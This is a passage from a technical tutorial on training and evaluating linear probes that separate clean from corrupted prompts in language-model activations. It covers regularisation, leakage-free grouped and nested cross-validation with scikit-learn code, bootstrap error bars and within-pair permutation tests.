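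When the feature space has more dimensions than there are training examples, many hyperplanes separate the training data. The penalty favours those with small weights, which can work well on new prompts if the real difference between clean and corrupted inputs is large. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* recommends avoiding such spaces because classifiers built in them shouldn't be expected to generalise, but that seems too strong for a probe with a penalty. Only the score on held-out pairs can show whether the probe generalises.

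### Separable data without a penalty

Suppose there are two training examples in one dimension, a clean one at −1 and a corrupted one at +1. With $b = 0$ and no penalty, the average loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w})$, which is 0.31 at $w = 1$, 0.0067 at $w = 5$ and 0.000045 at $w = 10$. The loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so there is no best $w$, and the fitted weight depends on the solver's stopping rule. A solver that stops when the slope drops below $10^{-4}$ will stop somewhere beyond $w = 9.2$, and a stricter tolerance would give a larger weight. With the penalty and $C = 1$, the minimum is at about $w = 0.67$.

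If some $w$ and $b$ separate the 640 activations in 768 dimensions, each doubling of both lowers the loss further. An unpenalised fit in scikit-learn also requires the columns of the data to be linearly independent, which is impossible with 768 columns and only 640 rows. The penalty therefore can't be turned off for the full vector, but it can be made very weak by raising $C$. As $C$ grows, the direction of $w$ approaches the normal of the hyperplane with the widest gap between the two classes.

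### Difference of means and linear discriminant analysis

Logistic regression is only one way to find a direction that separates clean from corrupted activations. The simplest alternative is the difference of means,

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu_{\text{corrupted}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}$$

which needs no solver and no penalty. It is fairly stable with little data. Braun computed it for 36 behaviours and found that, for most of them, the direction from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, which raises the similarity somewhat.

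Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how the activations vary within each class:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{corrupted}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the two classes. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to corruption. With 640 activations in 768 dimensions, the matrix has no inverse, so the researcher would have to adjust it first, usually by shrinking it towards a simpler matrix. In 64 dimensions, she can invert it without adjustment.

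A two-dimensional example shows how much these directions can differ. Let $s$ be −1 for clean prompts and +1 for corrupted ones, and let $m$ be an unrelated property of the prompt, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The first dimension of the activation is $s + m$ and the second is $m$, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The class means differ only in the first dimension, so the difference of means uses only that dimension and gets an AUROC of 0.75. LDA puts weights of about 4.1 and −3.9 on the two dimensions, which roughly subtracts the second from the first. This removes most of $m$ and raises the AUROC to 0.98.

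LDA and the difference of means agree if the activations vary equally in all directions within each class, without correlations. Logistic regression agrees with LDA if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the training set is large and the penalty is weak. It agrees with the difference of means if the penalty is very strong. Every $p_i$ is then close to 0.5, and with equal classes the formula for the weights becomes

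$$w \approx \frac{Cn}{4}\left(\mu_{\text{corrupted}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

As the researcher raises $C$, her probe moves away from the difference of means of the standardised activations and relies more on correlations between dimensions. This helps if she has enough data to estimate the correlations and hurts otherwise.

Logistic regression is a reasonable default because tuning $C$ covers much of this range. The difference of means is also worth computing, because if it scores about as well on held-out pairs, the two classes differ by a simple shift and the probe gains little from correlations between dimensions.

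### Why a large weight doesn't mark the signal

A dimension can have a large weight even if it carries no information about corruption by itself. In the two-dimensional example, the second dimension has almost as large a weight as the first because it helps to cancel $m$. Its distribution is identical for clean and corrupted prompts, so a probe on it alone would score 0.5.

Researchers who decode behaviour from brain recordings have the same problem, and many use a correction that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates the difference with an extreme case. One feature is the target minus some noise,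 and the other is that noise. Their sum equals the target, so both get a weight of 1, although the noise is unrelated to the target.

To turn a filter into a pattern, multiply it by the covariance matrix of the features, a formula that appears in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*:

$$a = \Sigma_X w$$

Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one dimension and the probe's output $w \cdot x$. In the two-dimensional example, the weights (4.1, −3.9) become the pattern (6.1, 0), whose second entry is correctly zero. With LDA weights, the pattern always points along the difference between the class means, so comparing those means in each dimension often gives the same information.

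An informative dimension can also have a small weight. If ten dimensions contain identical copies of a signal, the L2 penalty spreads the weight equally over all ten, so each looks unimportant.

A researcher who uses a probe to pick the 64 dimensions with the largest weights may include some that only cancel noise. Picking the 64 with the largest differences in means excludes those dimensions, but this can lower the score. In the two-dimensional example, ranking by difference in means would keep only the first dimension and lower AUROC from 0.98 to 0.75. Tillman and Mossing ranked their sparse autoencoder features this way and kept the top 1,000.

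### Linear or nonlinear

A small neural network could replace the logistic regression, and it would detect some differences that a linear probe misses. The main drawback is that a flexible probe may compute something that the model hasn't. Suppose the activation in the running example contains the second name and the name at the tenth token, each in its own set of dimensions, and the model has never compared them. When all names come from one shared pool, each name by itself is equally likely in clean and corrupted prompts, so a linear probe can't be expected to beat chance. A neural network with enough training data could learn to check whether the two names match. It would score well, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had detected the repetition.

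A linear probe is also easier to fit than a neural network, because its loss has one minimum and the researcher doesn't have to choose a network size, learning rate and stopping time for every slice. It gives the researcher a single direction $w$ to change in a later causal test.

A nonlinear probe may be useful because models don't have to store information linearly. In the division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, the model's own nonlinear output stage recovered an answer that a linear probe mostly missed. Steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, provides weaker evidence. Braun found that steering was less reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations overlapped along the difference of means, and suggested that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. But noisy or badly chosen prompts could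 produce the same overlap. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available when the aim is to estimate how much information an activation contains in any form.

A linear probe can memorise its training data, as the 768-dimensional probe shows. A control task, in which the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels, measures this ability for both linear and neural-network probes. For most clean-versus-corrupted questions, a linear probe is the better first choice because its success is easier to interpret. If it scores near chance, a small neural network is worth trying next. A high score from the network would show that the two classes differ, but not that the model has computed the comparison.

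### Setting C for slices of different sizes

To compare her 64 dimensions with all 768, the researcher might fix one value of $C$ and use it for both. That isn't as fair as it looks. Suppose every standardised dimension differs between the classes by the same amount $\delta$. To separate the average outputs of the two classes by $g$, a probe on $d$ dimensions needs a weight of $g/(d\delta)$ on each, and the sum of squared weights is

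$$d\left(\frac{g}{d\delta}\right)^2 = \frac{g^2}{d\,\delta^2}$$

This is one twelfth as large with 768 dimensions as with 64, so the same $C$ regularizes a probe on the small slice much more strongly. But the large slice may need a stronger penalty because it gives the probe far more ways to fit noise. These effects work in opposite directions, so no simple formula converts a good $C$ for one size into a good $C$ for another.

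It is fairer to fix the procedure for choosing $C$ and let the value vary. The researcher uses the same grid, inner folds and selection score for her slice, every random slice and the full vector. Roy and colleagues tried five values from 0.001 to 10. The best value that Tillman and Mossing found for raw activations would lie at the edge of that grid, so a wider one, say from $10^{-5}$ to 10 in factors of ten, is safer. If the chosen value is still at an edge, she should extend the grid for all slices.

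Even when slices are the same size, tuning $C$ on the chosen 64 dimensions and reusing it for the random ones gives the chosen slice an advantage. Tuning $C$ separately for each slice avoids this. With 1,000 random slices, 5 outer folds, 5 inner folds and 7 values of $C$, that takes about 180,000 fits, or half an hour at a hundredth of a second each. A faster option is to use the one $C$ that works best on average for the random slices on the chosen slice as well. If that value is wrong for the chosen slice, the comparison will understate its performance.

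The selection score should be log loss or AUROC, because accuracy is too coarse. An inner fold of 64 pairs has only 128 activations, so accuracy changes in steps of 0.8 percentage points and many values of $C$ tie. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegressionCV*, which chooses $C$ by cross-validation, currently uses accuracy by default and will switch to log loss in version 1.11. Setting the score explicitly keeps the results from changing with an upgrade.

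## Splitting the data into folds without leakage

Cross-validation uses every pair for both training and testing, but never both at once. The score is fair only if no information about the test prompts reaches the probe during training. Leakage usually raises the score, but with paired prompts it can also push it far below 50%.

### The k-fold procedure

Step by step, the 5-fold cross-validation in the running example works like this:

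1. The researcher gives both activations in a pair the same pair number. She shuffles the pairs and divides them into five folds of 80.
2. She sets one fold aside for testing.
3. On the other 320 pairs, she standardises the activations, chooses $C$ and fits the probe.
4. She scores the fitted probe on the 160 activations in the test fold.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 until each fold has been the test fold once.
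6. She averages the five scores.

A single split into training and test pairs is simpler than using folds, but the score depends more on which pairs land in the test set. The textbook chapter *Resampling* compares the two methods on simulated regression data. For a cubic curve, the standard deviation of the error estimate across simulations was 0.027 with a single split and 0.010 with five folds.

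Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same population, not the error of the particular model trained on the data at hand. A probe's average score is best understood in the same way. An average AUROC of 0.80 means that probes trained like this on about 320 pairs tend to score about 0.80 on new pairs from the same source. To find out how good one particular $w$ is, such as the one finally trained on all 400 pairs, the researcher needs to test it on fresh pairs.

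The score applies only to prompts from the same source as the data. If every prompt in the data is about two people and a drink, the score doesn't apply to prompts about anything else.

### Choosing the number of folds

With more folds, each probe trains on more pairs, so its score is closer to that of a probe trained on all 400. How much this matters depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose that the dimensions are independent and that a probe with unlimited training data would reach 80% accuracy. A difference-of-means probe would then score roughly as follows:

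| | Training pairs | Probes to train | Accuracy with 64 dimensions | Accuracy with 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 folds | 320 | 5 | 78.5% | 69.6% |
| 10 folds | 360 | 10 | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Leave one pair out | 399 | 400 | 78.7% | 70.8% |

The number of folds hardly affects the score for a 64-dimension slice, but five-fold cross-validation underestimates the score for the full vector by about one percentage point.

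Lecture slides from the University of Michigan give the usual advice that leave-one-out has the least bias but high variance, and that 5 or 10 folds are a good compromise. The high variance is less certain for a probe with a penalty, because dropping one pair barely changes the fit.

Leave-one-out also puts only one pair in each test fold. That allows a single comparison between a corrupted and a clean activation, so the researcher would have to pool scores from 400 slightly different probes to compute an ordinary AUROC. Leaving out one activation instead of one pair is worse, because the training data then contain 400 activations of one class and 399 of the other. If the probe finds no signal, its constant $b$ favours the larger class, but the left-out activation always belongs to the smaller one, so accuracy is 0%.

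Five folds are a sensible default for the running example. Ten are worth the extra time if the researcher has only about 100 pairs or cares about the exact score of the full vector.

### Why both prompts in a pair belong in the same fold

Suppose the researcher ignores the pair numbers and shuffles the 800 activations individually. Many pairs will then have one member in training and the other in the test fold. To see what happens, write the two activations in a pair as

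$$x_{\text{corrupted}} = s + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta, \qquad x_{\text{clean}} = s - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$$

The vector $s$ represents what the two prompts share, such as the first two names and the rest of the sentence, and it varies from pair to pair. The vector $\delta$ is the difference the corruption makes, which may be small compared with $s$, particularly at the last token.

Let $z(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the probe's output before it becomes a probability. If the corrupted activation is in training and the clean one is in the test fold, then

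$$z(x_{\text{clean}}) = z(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - w \cdot \delta$$

Training tends to make $z(x_{\text{corrupted}})$ positive, which is correct for that activation. The clean activation gets the right label only if $w \cdot \delta$ is larger than $z(x_{\text{corrupted}})$. A flexible probe can make $z(x_{\text{corrupted}})$ large by using details of $s$ that have nothing to do with corruption. If $\delta$ is small, the probe then gives the clean activation its partner's label, which is always wrong.

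Those details enter the probe through its weights, $w = C\sum(y_i - p_i)x_i$. If both members of a pair are in training and the probe gives each a probability near 0.5, their shared part $s$ nearly cancels, leaving about $\tfrac{1}{2}C\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between them. If only one member is in training, it contributes about $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}Cs$, so the whole shared part enters the weights.

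In the running example, an individual shuffle leaves about 256 pairs entirely in training, splits 128 and puts 16 entirely in the test fold, so 128 of the 160 test activations have a partner in training. Suppose that corruption makes almost no difference, that the entries of $s$ are independent with variance 1 and that the penalty is strong. For a test activation with a partner in training, the partner contributes about $\lVert s\rVert^2 \approx 768$ towards the wrong label (leaving out a common factor). The other 127 split pairs contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{127 \times 768} \approx 312$. The probe therefore picks the wrong label for these activations about 99% of the time. The remaining 32 test activations form whole pairs, and since the probe gives both members of a pair the same label, exactly half are right. Overall accuracy is about 11%.

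With 64 dimensions, the partner's contribution is 64 and the standard deviation is about 90. The wrong label wins 76% of the time, and overall accuracy is about 29%.

Real activations have correlated dimensions, so the effect will usually be weaker than this. It is also harder to notice when clean and corrupted prompts really differ. A probe that would reach 80% accuracy with proper folds might reach 70% with split pairs, which wouldn't look suspicious. The drop in accuracy also depends on the number of dimensions, which distorts any comparison between a small slice and the full vector.

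In one experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, some probes scored below 50%, worse than chance, on held-out statements. The probes were logistic regressions trained to predict properties such as truth from activations with 5,120 dimensions. The data were 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, and the researcher used a random 80% of each set for training.

The likely explanation applies even to data without pairs. Suppose ten of the statements mention India, five true and five false. If four true ones and two false ones land in the training set, one true and three false ones remain for testing. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true will then be wrong on three of those four test statements. With 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, a probe can easily learn such chance patterns. The negated set probably made the problem worse, because negating a true statement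 gives a nearly identical false one, and the random split often put one in training and the other in testing.

One suggested remedy was to draw both the training and test sets with replacement from all the statements. That removes the systematic reversal, but it puts some statements in both sets with the same label, which raises the score. Keeping all statements about each country in the same fold avoids both problems.

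The India effect can also arise in balanced data. Suppose the researcher makes every name appear exactly four times at the tenth token in clean prompts and four times in corrupted ones. A name that appears there more often in clean than in corrupted training prompts must then appear less often in clean than in corrupted test prompts. Drawing the names at random for each pair, as in the running example, avoids this because the names in one pair carry no information about the names in another.

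Some researchers subtract the average of each pair from both of its members to remove $s$. The activations become $+\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$, and splitting pairs across folds now has the opposite effect. If the probe labels the training member correctly and $b$ is zero, it must also label the test member correctly, because the two activations are the same vector with opposite signs. In 768 dimensions, a probe can fit all the training differences even if they are pure noise, so accuracy would be about 90%, averaged over 100% for the 128 activations with a partner in training and 50% for the other 32. Subtracting the average is legitimate if each pair stays within one fold, but it changes the task to telling which of two matched prompts is corrupted, which is easier than judging a single prompt.

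### Near-duplicates with the same label

If near-duplicates share a label, splitting them across folds inflates the score. Suppose a researcher writes 100 different prompts, corrupts 50 of them and adds three paraphrases of each prompt, all with the same label as the original. She has 400 prompts in 100 families of four. If she shuffles them individually into five folds, more than 99% of the test prompts will have a relative in training. A probe that gives each test prompt its relative's label will be right more than 99% of the time, even if corruption makes no difference to the activations. In that case, the expected accuracy would be 50% if she kept each family in one fold.

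The direction of the bias depends on the labels within a family. If a family has one clean prompt and three corrupted versions of it, all the clean prompt's relatives are corrupted, while each corrupted prompt has one clean relative. A probe that relies on family resemblance will tend to give the clean prompt the higher corruption score, so AUROC falls below 0.5.

Grouped folds solve the problem in both directions because no family appears on both sides of the split. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used them for multiple-choice questions in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. Their probe predicted how far a model's probability for an answer option was from the ideal value of 1 for the right option or 0 for any other. A question's options all share its text, so they kept each question's options together when they split 10,000 questions into 80% for training and 20% for validation.

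Ignoring groups doesn't always inflate scores noticeably. Goel and colleagues found that grouping by base problem changed AUROC by at most 0.003, but their probes already detected corruption almost perfectly.

How to group the examples depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grouping by pair is enough for a claim about new prompts of the same kind. If the 400 pairs come from ten sentence patterns and she wants to claim that the probe works on new patterns, she has to keep all the pairs from each pattern in the same fold. Goel and colleagues generated their 500 base problems from twelve template functions, so grouping by problem still leaves problems from the same templates in both the training and test sets.

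### What to refit inside each training fold

Even with whole pairs in each fold, test data can leak through steps that the researcher carries out before the split. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, teaches the general rule in its course notes: every part of model selection belongs inside the cross-validation loop. For a probe, this covers the following steps:

| Step | Uses labels | Likely effect of doing it once on all 800 activations |
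|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | No | Very small |
| Principal component analysis | No | Usually small, but larger with few examples and many dimensions |
| Choice of $C$ | Yes | Small, since there are only a few values to choose from |
| Choice of layer or token position | Yes | Grows with the number of options |
| Choice of dimensions | Yes | Can turn pure noise into a high score |

Fitting standardisation or principal component analysis (PCA) before splitting the data uses the test activations but not their labels, so the harm is limited. Cross-validating a scikit-learn pipeline that includes these steps avoids the leak, because the pipeline refits them on each training fold.

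The choice of layer is easier to get wrong. A researcher who tries twelve layers and reports the best cross-validated score is using the test labels to choose the layer. If the true accuracy were 50% at every layer, each score on 800 test activations would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and the best of twelve independent scores would average about 53%. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real bias would be smaller.

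Roy and colleagues followed the rule for some steps but not for others. They fitted PCA on the training folds only and chose $C$ by nested cross-validation, but for their main comparison they reported the probe's best score over five token positions at the "optimal" layer. This probably makes the probes look a little better than they were. It doesn't undermine their finding that the model's own output confidence detected false answers better than the probes did in the five largest models, because the bias favours the probes.

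### Choosing dimensions on all the data

Choosing dimensions carries the greatest risk of leakage because there are so many to choose from. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, has an example with 50 examples in two classes and 5,000 random noise predictors. The lecture slides *cross validation and the bootstrap* use the same design. An analyst finds the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 50 examples, then cross-validates a classifier on those 100 alone. No classifier can do better than 50% error on new data, but in the textbook a nearest-neighbour classifier had an average cross-validated error of 3% over 50 simulations.

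A short calculation shows that we should expect an error this low. With 50 examples, the correlation between a noise predictor and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The top 100 of the 5,000 predictors have correlations beyond about ±0.33, averaging about 0.38 in magnitude. Because the analyst used every example to pick them, each one tends to favor the right label in both the training and test folds. Combining 100 of these weak predictors gives the right label almost every time.

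For a difference-of-means probe on independent noise dimensions, the cross-validated accuracy after such a selection is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{q-1}{\sqrt{q + \frac{1}{k-1}}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the number of chosen dimensions, $k$ is the number of folds and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The quantity $q$ measures how extreme the chosen dimensions are. It is their average squared correlation with the labels, divided by the average for all noise dimensions. For dimensions chosen at random, $q = 1$ and the accuracy is 50%. For the top 2% it is about 7.2, and for the top 64 of 768 it is about 4.7.

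| Examples | Dimensions to choose from | Chosen | Cross-validated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 77% | 50% |
| 800 | 768 | 64 | 68% | 50% |

The middle row uses the sizes from an exercise in Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, in which an analyst picks 20 of 1,000 gene measurements using all 200 people and then runs 10-fold cross-validation. The last row uses the sizes from the running example. If the activations were pure noise and the researcher picked her 64 dimensions by their difference in means over all 400 pairs, her slice would still score about 68%, with an AUROC of about 0.75, while random slices of 64 would score 50%. She would wrongly conclude that her slice contains the difference between clean and corrupted prompts, when it scored higher only because she had used the test pairs to pick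 its dimensions. The gain would be smaller if the two activations in each pair were similar, since their class averages would then differ less by chance.

The same thing happens when there is a real difference spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. Every slice of 64 dimensions is equally good on new prompts, but the chosen one still scores higher in cross-validation.

Selection leakage reversed a published result in Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They estimated two kinds of difficulty for 1,040 planning questions from eight tasks. They then trained linear probes on Qwen 3.5 27B to predict both values, each time holding out one whole task. To find out whether a few neurons carried the information, they picked the 50 out of 5,120 in one layer that correlated most with each kind of difficulty. At first they computed these correlations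 across all the questions. In the latest version of the paper, they repeat the selection inside each training fold. The table gives the mean squared error, for which lower is better:

| | First difficulty: 50 neurons | First difficulty: full layer | Second difficulty: 50 neurons | Second difficulty: full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.79 | 1.98 | 2.53 | 3.65 |
| Selection inside each fold | 1.53 | 1.25 | 4.75 | 4.18 |

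The earlier result seemed to show that a few neurons held most of the information. When Huang and colleagues select the neurons inside the folds, the full layer does better than the small subsets on both measures, and they no longer claim an advantage for the subsets. The full layer's errors also changed, so the two versions must differ in more than the selection step, and the table doesn't isolate the effect of that step. Some leakage also remains, because they chose the layer by its error on the held-out tasks.

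People are most tempted to select features on all the data when a score obtained without leakage is disappointing. *A Case Study* describes a researcher who had 150 samples and about 10,000 predictors and wanted 80% accuracy. A broad search with proper cross-validation reached just under 60%. The chapter presents the project as a warning about combining feature selection and resampling incorrectly.

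### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets the researcher choose settings and dimensions without using the test labels. It puts one cross-validation inside another. The inner one makes the choices, and the outer one scores the result. Suppose she wants to choose both $C$ and the 64 dimensions from the data:

1. She divides the 400 pairs into five outer folds of 80 and sets one aside.
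2. She divides the remaining 320 pairs into five inner folds of 64.
3. For each value of $C$, she trains on four inner folds and tests on the fifth, five times over. Each time she standardises the activations and picks the 64 dimensions again, using only the four training folds.
4. She takes the $C$ with the best average inner score.
5. With that $C$, she repeats the standardisation, the selection and the fit on all 320 pairs.
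6. She scores this probe once on the 80 pairs from step 1.
7. She repeats steps 1 to 6 for the other four outer folds and averages the five outer scores.

The inner scores serve only to choose $C$. The best of them is slightly too high because she picked it for being the best, so she doesn't report it. (Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, which estimates how uncertain a score is.)

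In scikit-learn, the whole procedure fits in one loop:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.feature_selection import SelectKBest, f_classif
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score
from sklearn.model_selection import GridSearchCV, GroupKFold
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

# X: 800 x 768 activations; y: 0 = clean, 1 = corrupted
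# pair: the pair number of each row, so every number occurs twice
outer = GroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=0)
inner = GroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=1)

aurocs = []
for train, test in outer.split(X, y, groups=pair):
    assert not set(pair[train]) & set(pair[test]), "split pair"
    search = GridSearchCV(
        make_pipeline(
            StandardScaler(),
            SelectKBest(f_classif, k=64),   # omit if the slice is fixed
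            LogisticRegression(max_iter=5000),
        ),
        param_grid={"logisticregression__C": np.logspace(-5, 1, 7)},
        scoring="neg_log_loss",
        cv=inner,
    )
    search.fit(X[train], y[train], groups=pair[train])
    aurocs.append(roc_auc_score(y[test], search.decision_function(X[test])))

print(np.mean(aurocs))
```

`GroupKFold` keeps all rows with the same pair number in one fold. Both the inner and outer loops need it. If the researcher wrote `cv=5` instead of `cv=inner`, scikit-learn would balance the classes but ignore the pair numbers. The outer score would still be free of leakage, but split pairs would distort the inner scores and probably lead her to choose a stronger penalty than she needs.

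The nested score measures the whole procedure, including the selection. Each outer fold may select a different set of 64 dimensions, so the average score doesn't describe any one set. Overlap among the five sets is weak evidence that the shared dimensions separate clean from corrupted inputs. Any two outer training sets share 240 of their 320 pairs, so many of the same dimensions would be selected in both even if the data were pure noise.

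To make a claim about one particular slice, the researcher has to choose it using other prompts. She could write 200 more pairs, use them to select the 64 dimensions, and then run ordinary 5-fold cross-validation on the original 400 pairs with the slice fixed. Only $C$ then needs an inner loop. The slice in the running example meets this condition if her reason for suspecting those dimensions didn't come from these 400 pairs.

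A single three-way split can replace nested cross-validation when there is plenty of data. Miao and colleagues trained on one set of questions, chose the layer and other settings on a second, and reported scores on a third.

Setting aside some pairs before any of this begins also helps. *Resampling* recommends such an untouched test set as a quick check that the cross-validation was correct. If the researcher had picked her 64 dimensions using all 400 pairs and scored 68% from noise, her probe would score about 50% on 100 fresh pairs. The check works only if she doesn't change the probe after seeing the result.

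## Error bars and shuffled-label tests

Suppose a probe on the researcher's 64-dimension slice reaches 67% accuracy in 5-fold cross-validation (an invented figure, like the rest of the running example). Another 400 pairs from the same source would give a slightly different score, so she needs an error bar. She also needs to know how high the score could get by luck if clean and corrupted activations didn't differ, especially if she tried several layers before choosing one.

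### Why the spread across folds is not a standard error

The five fold scores aren't independent, so their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$ is not a reliable standard error. Any two of the five probes share 240 of their 320 training pairs, and each test fold is also part of the training data for the other four probes.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of a cross-validated score into three parts. With $n$ independent examples (here, pairs) in folds of $m$, it is

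$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error on one example, $\omega$ is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between errors in different folds. In the running example the three coefficients are 0.0025, 0.1975 and 0.8. A $\gamma$ of only $\sigma^2/320$ therefore adds as much variance as the whole first term.

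If $\gamma$ is positive, the five scores tend to be too high or too low together, and a shared shift doesn't change their spread. On average, the squared standard error computed from the folds equals the true variance of the mean score minus $\gamma$.

Bengio and Grandvalet conclude that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution. Information about $\gamma$ comes from multiplying errors in different folds, but the average of such a product is $\gamma + \mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean error. To cancel $\mu^2$, an estimator's weights on the three kinds of product would have to add up to zero. But to get the variance right, they would have to equal the three coefficients above, which add up to one. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because it reuses the same examples.

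The size of the problem depends on how stable the fitted model is. In their simulations of least-squares regression with 30 inputs, $\gamma$ mattered a lot in small samples but little in large ones. When they added outliers, $\gamma$ still contributed as much as $\sigma^2$, even with 20 examples per parameter.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) ran a similar check with linear classifiers because brain-imaging studies often have small samples. The simulated classifiers had a true accuracy of about 75%. Each of 1,000 simulations compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The table gives the margin of error in percentage points. The error should exceed this margin only 5% of the time in each direction.

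| Examples | Leave-one-out: margin from folds | Leave-one-out: actual margin | 50 random splits: margin from splits | 50 random splits: actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The estimated margin of error is about four times too small because it is calculated from 50 random splits of the same data, each with 20% held out for testing. Each extra split shrinks the estimate without adding any data.

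A standard error estimated from only five folds is also very noisy. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained probes on 191 multiple-choice questions to predict the answer from a vision-language model's activations, and reported standard errors across five folds. Two versions of the model had nearly the same probe accuracy, 50.2% and 48.7%, but their standard errors were 4.8 and 1.7 points. The usual formula for 191 independent predictions gives 3.6 points for both.

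### Standard errors that count pairs

For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs, with two predictions per pair, the usual formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1+\rho)}{2n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being right on one prompt in a pair and being right on the other. If all 800 predictions are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the standard error at 67% is about 0.017. If the probe is always right on both prompts or wrong on both, $\rho = 1$. Each pair then counts only once, and the standard error is about 0.024.

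The correlation can also be negative. The two activations in a pair are often similar, so the probe tends to give both the same label and is then right about exactly one. If it never got both prompts in a pair wrong, $\rho$ would be about −0.49 and the standard error about 0.012. To calculate the standard error without assuming a value for $\rho$, the researcher records the share of correct predictions for each pair (0, 0.5 or 1), takes the standard deviation of the 400 values and divides it by $\sqrt{400} = 20$.

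This calculation treats the fitted probes as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on different pairs. That variation may be small. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which needed no training, the errors were about as large, so most of the uncertainty came from having few test examples.

### A bootstrap over pairs

To include the variation from training, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing from the data she has:

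1. She draws 400 pairs at random with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
2. She puts all copies of a pair in the same fold. Otherwise the duplicates would inflate the score.
3. She reruns the whole cross-validation, including standardisation, the choice of $C$ and any selection of dimensions.
4. She repeats steps 1 to 3 a few hundred times and takes the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error.

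This works for AUROC as well as accuracy. With 200 repetitions and the grid of seven values of $C$, it takes about 36,000 fits, or six minutes at 0.01 seconds per fit.

Each bootstrap draw contains only about 253 different pairs, so the refitted probes have less to learn from and tend to score lower than the original probe. The researcher should therefore use the bootstrap only for the width of the error bar and centre the bar on the original score. The width is approximate and probably somewhat too large, because probes trained on fewer pairs vary more.

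To compare two layers, or her slice with the full vector, she should use the same drawn pairs for both and record the difference in score for each draw. Some draws are easier than others for both probes, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. Two separate error bars can overlap even when the difference is clear.

### The shuffled-label test

An error bar describes how uncertain a score is. To learn what score the whole procedure would produce without any real difference, the researcher can run it on shuffled labels. Statisticians call this a permutation test:

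1. She runs the whole procedure with the real labels and records the score.
2. She tosses a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, she swaps the two labels, so that the clean prompt counts as corrupted and the corrupted one as clean.
3. She reruns everything that uses labels and records the new score.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, for example 999, and counts the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Call this count $b$.

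The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If corruption makes no difference to the activations, the real labels are one of $2^{400}$ equally likely ways to mark one prompt in each pair as corrupted. The real score should then be equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled scores. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real labelling, so $p$ is never zero. With 999 shuffles, its smallest possible value is 0.001.

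Swapping labels within pairs matters because it keeps one clean and one corrupted label in each pair. Suppose the two activations in each pair are so similar that the probe always gives them the same label. Every shuffle made by swapping within pairs then gives exactly 50% accuracy. If the researcher shuffled all 800 labels freely, about half of the pairs would get two identical labels, and the probe would be right on both or wrong on both in each of those pairs. Accuracy would then vary across shuffles with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, which could hide a small but real effect.

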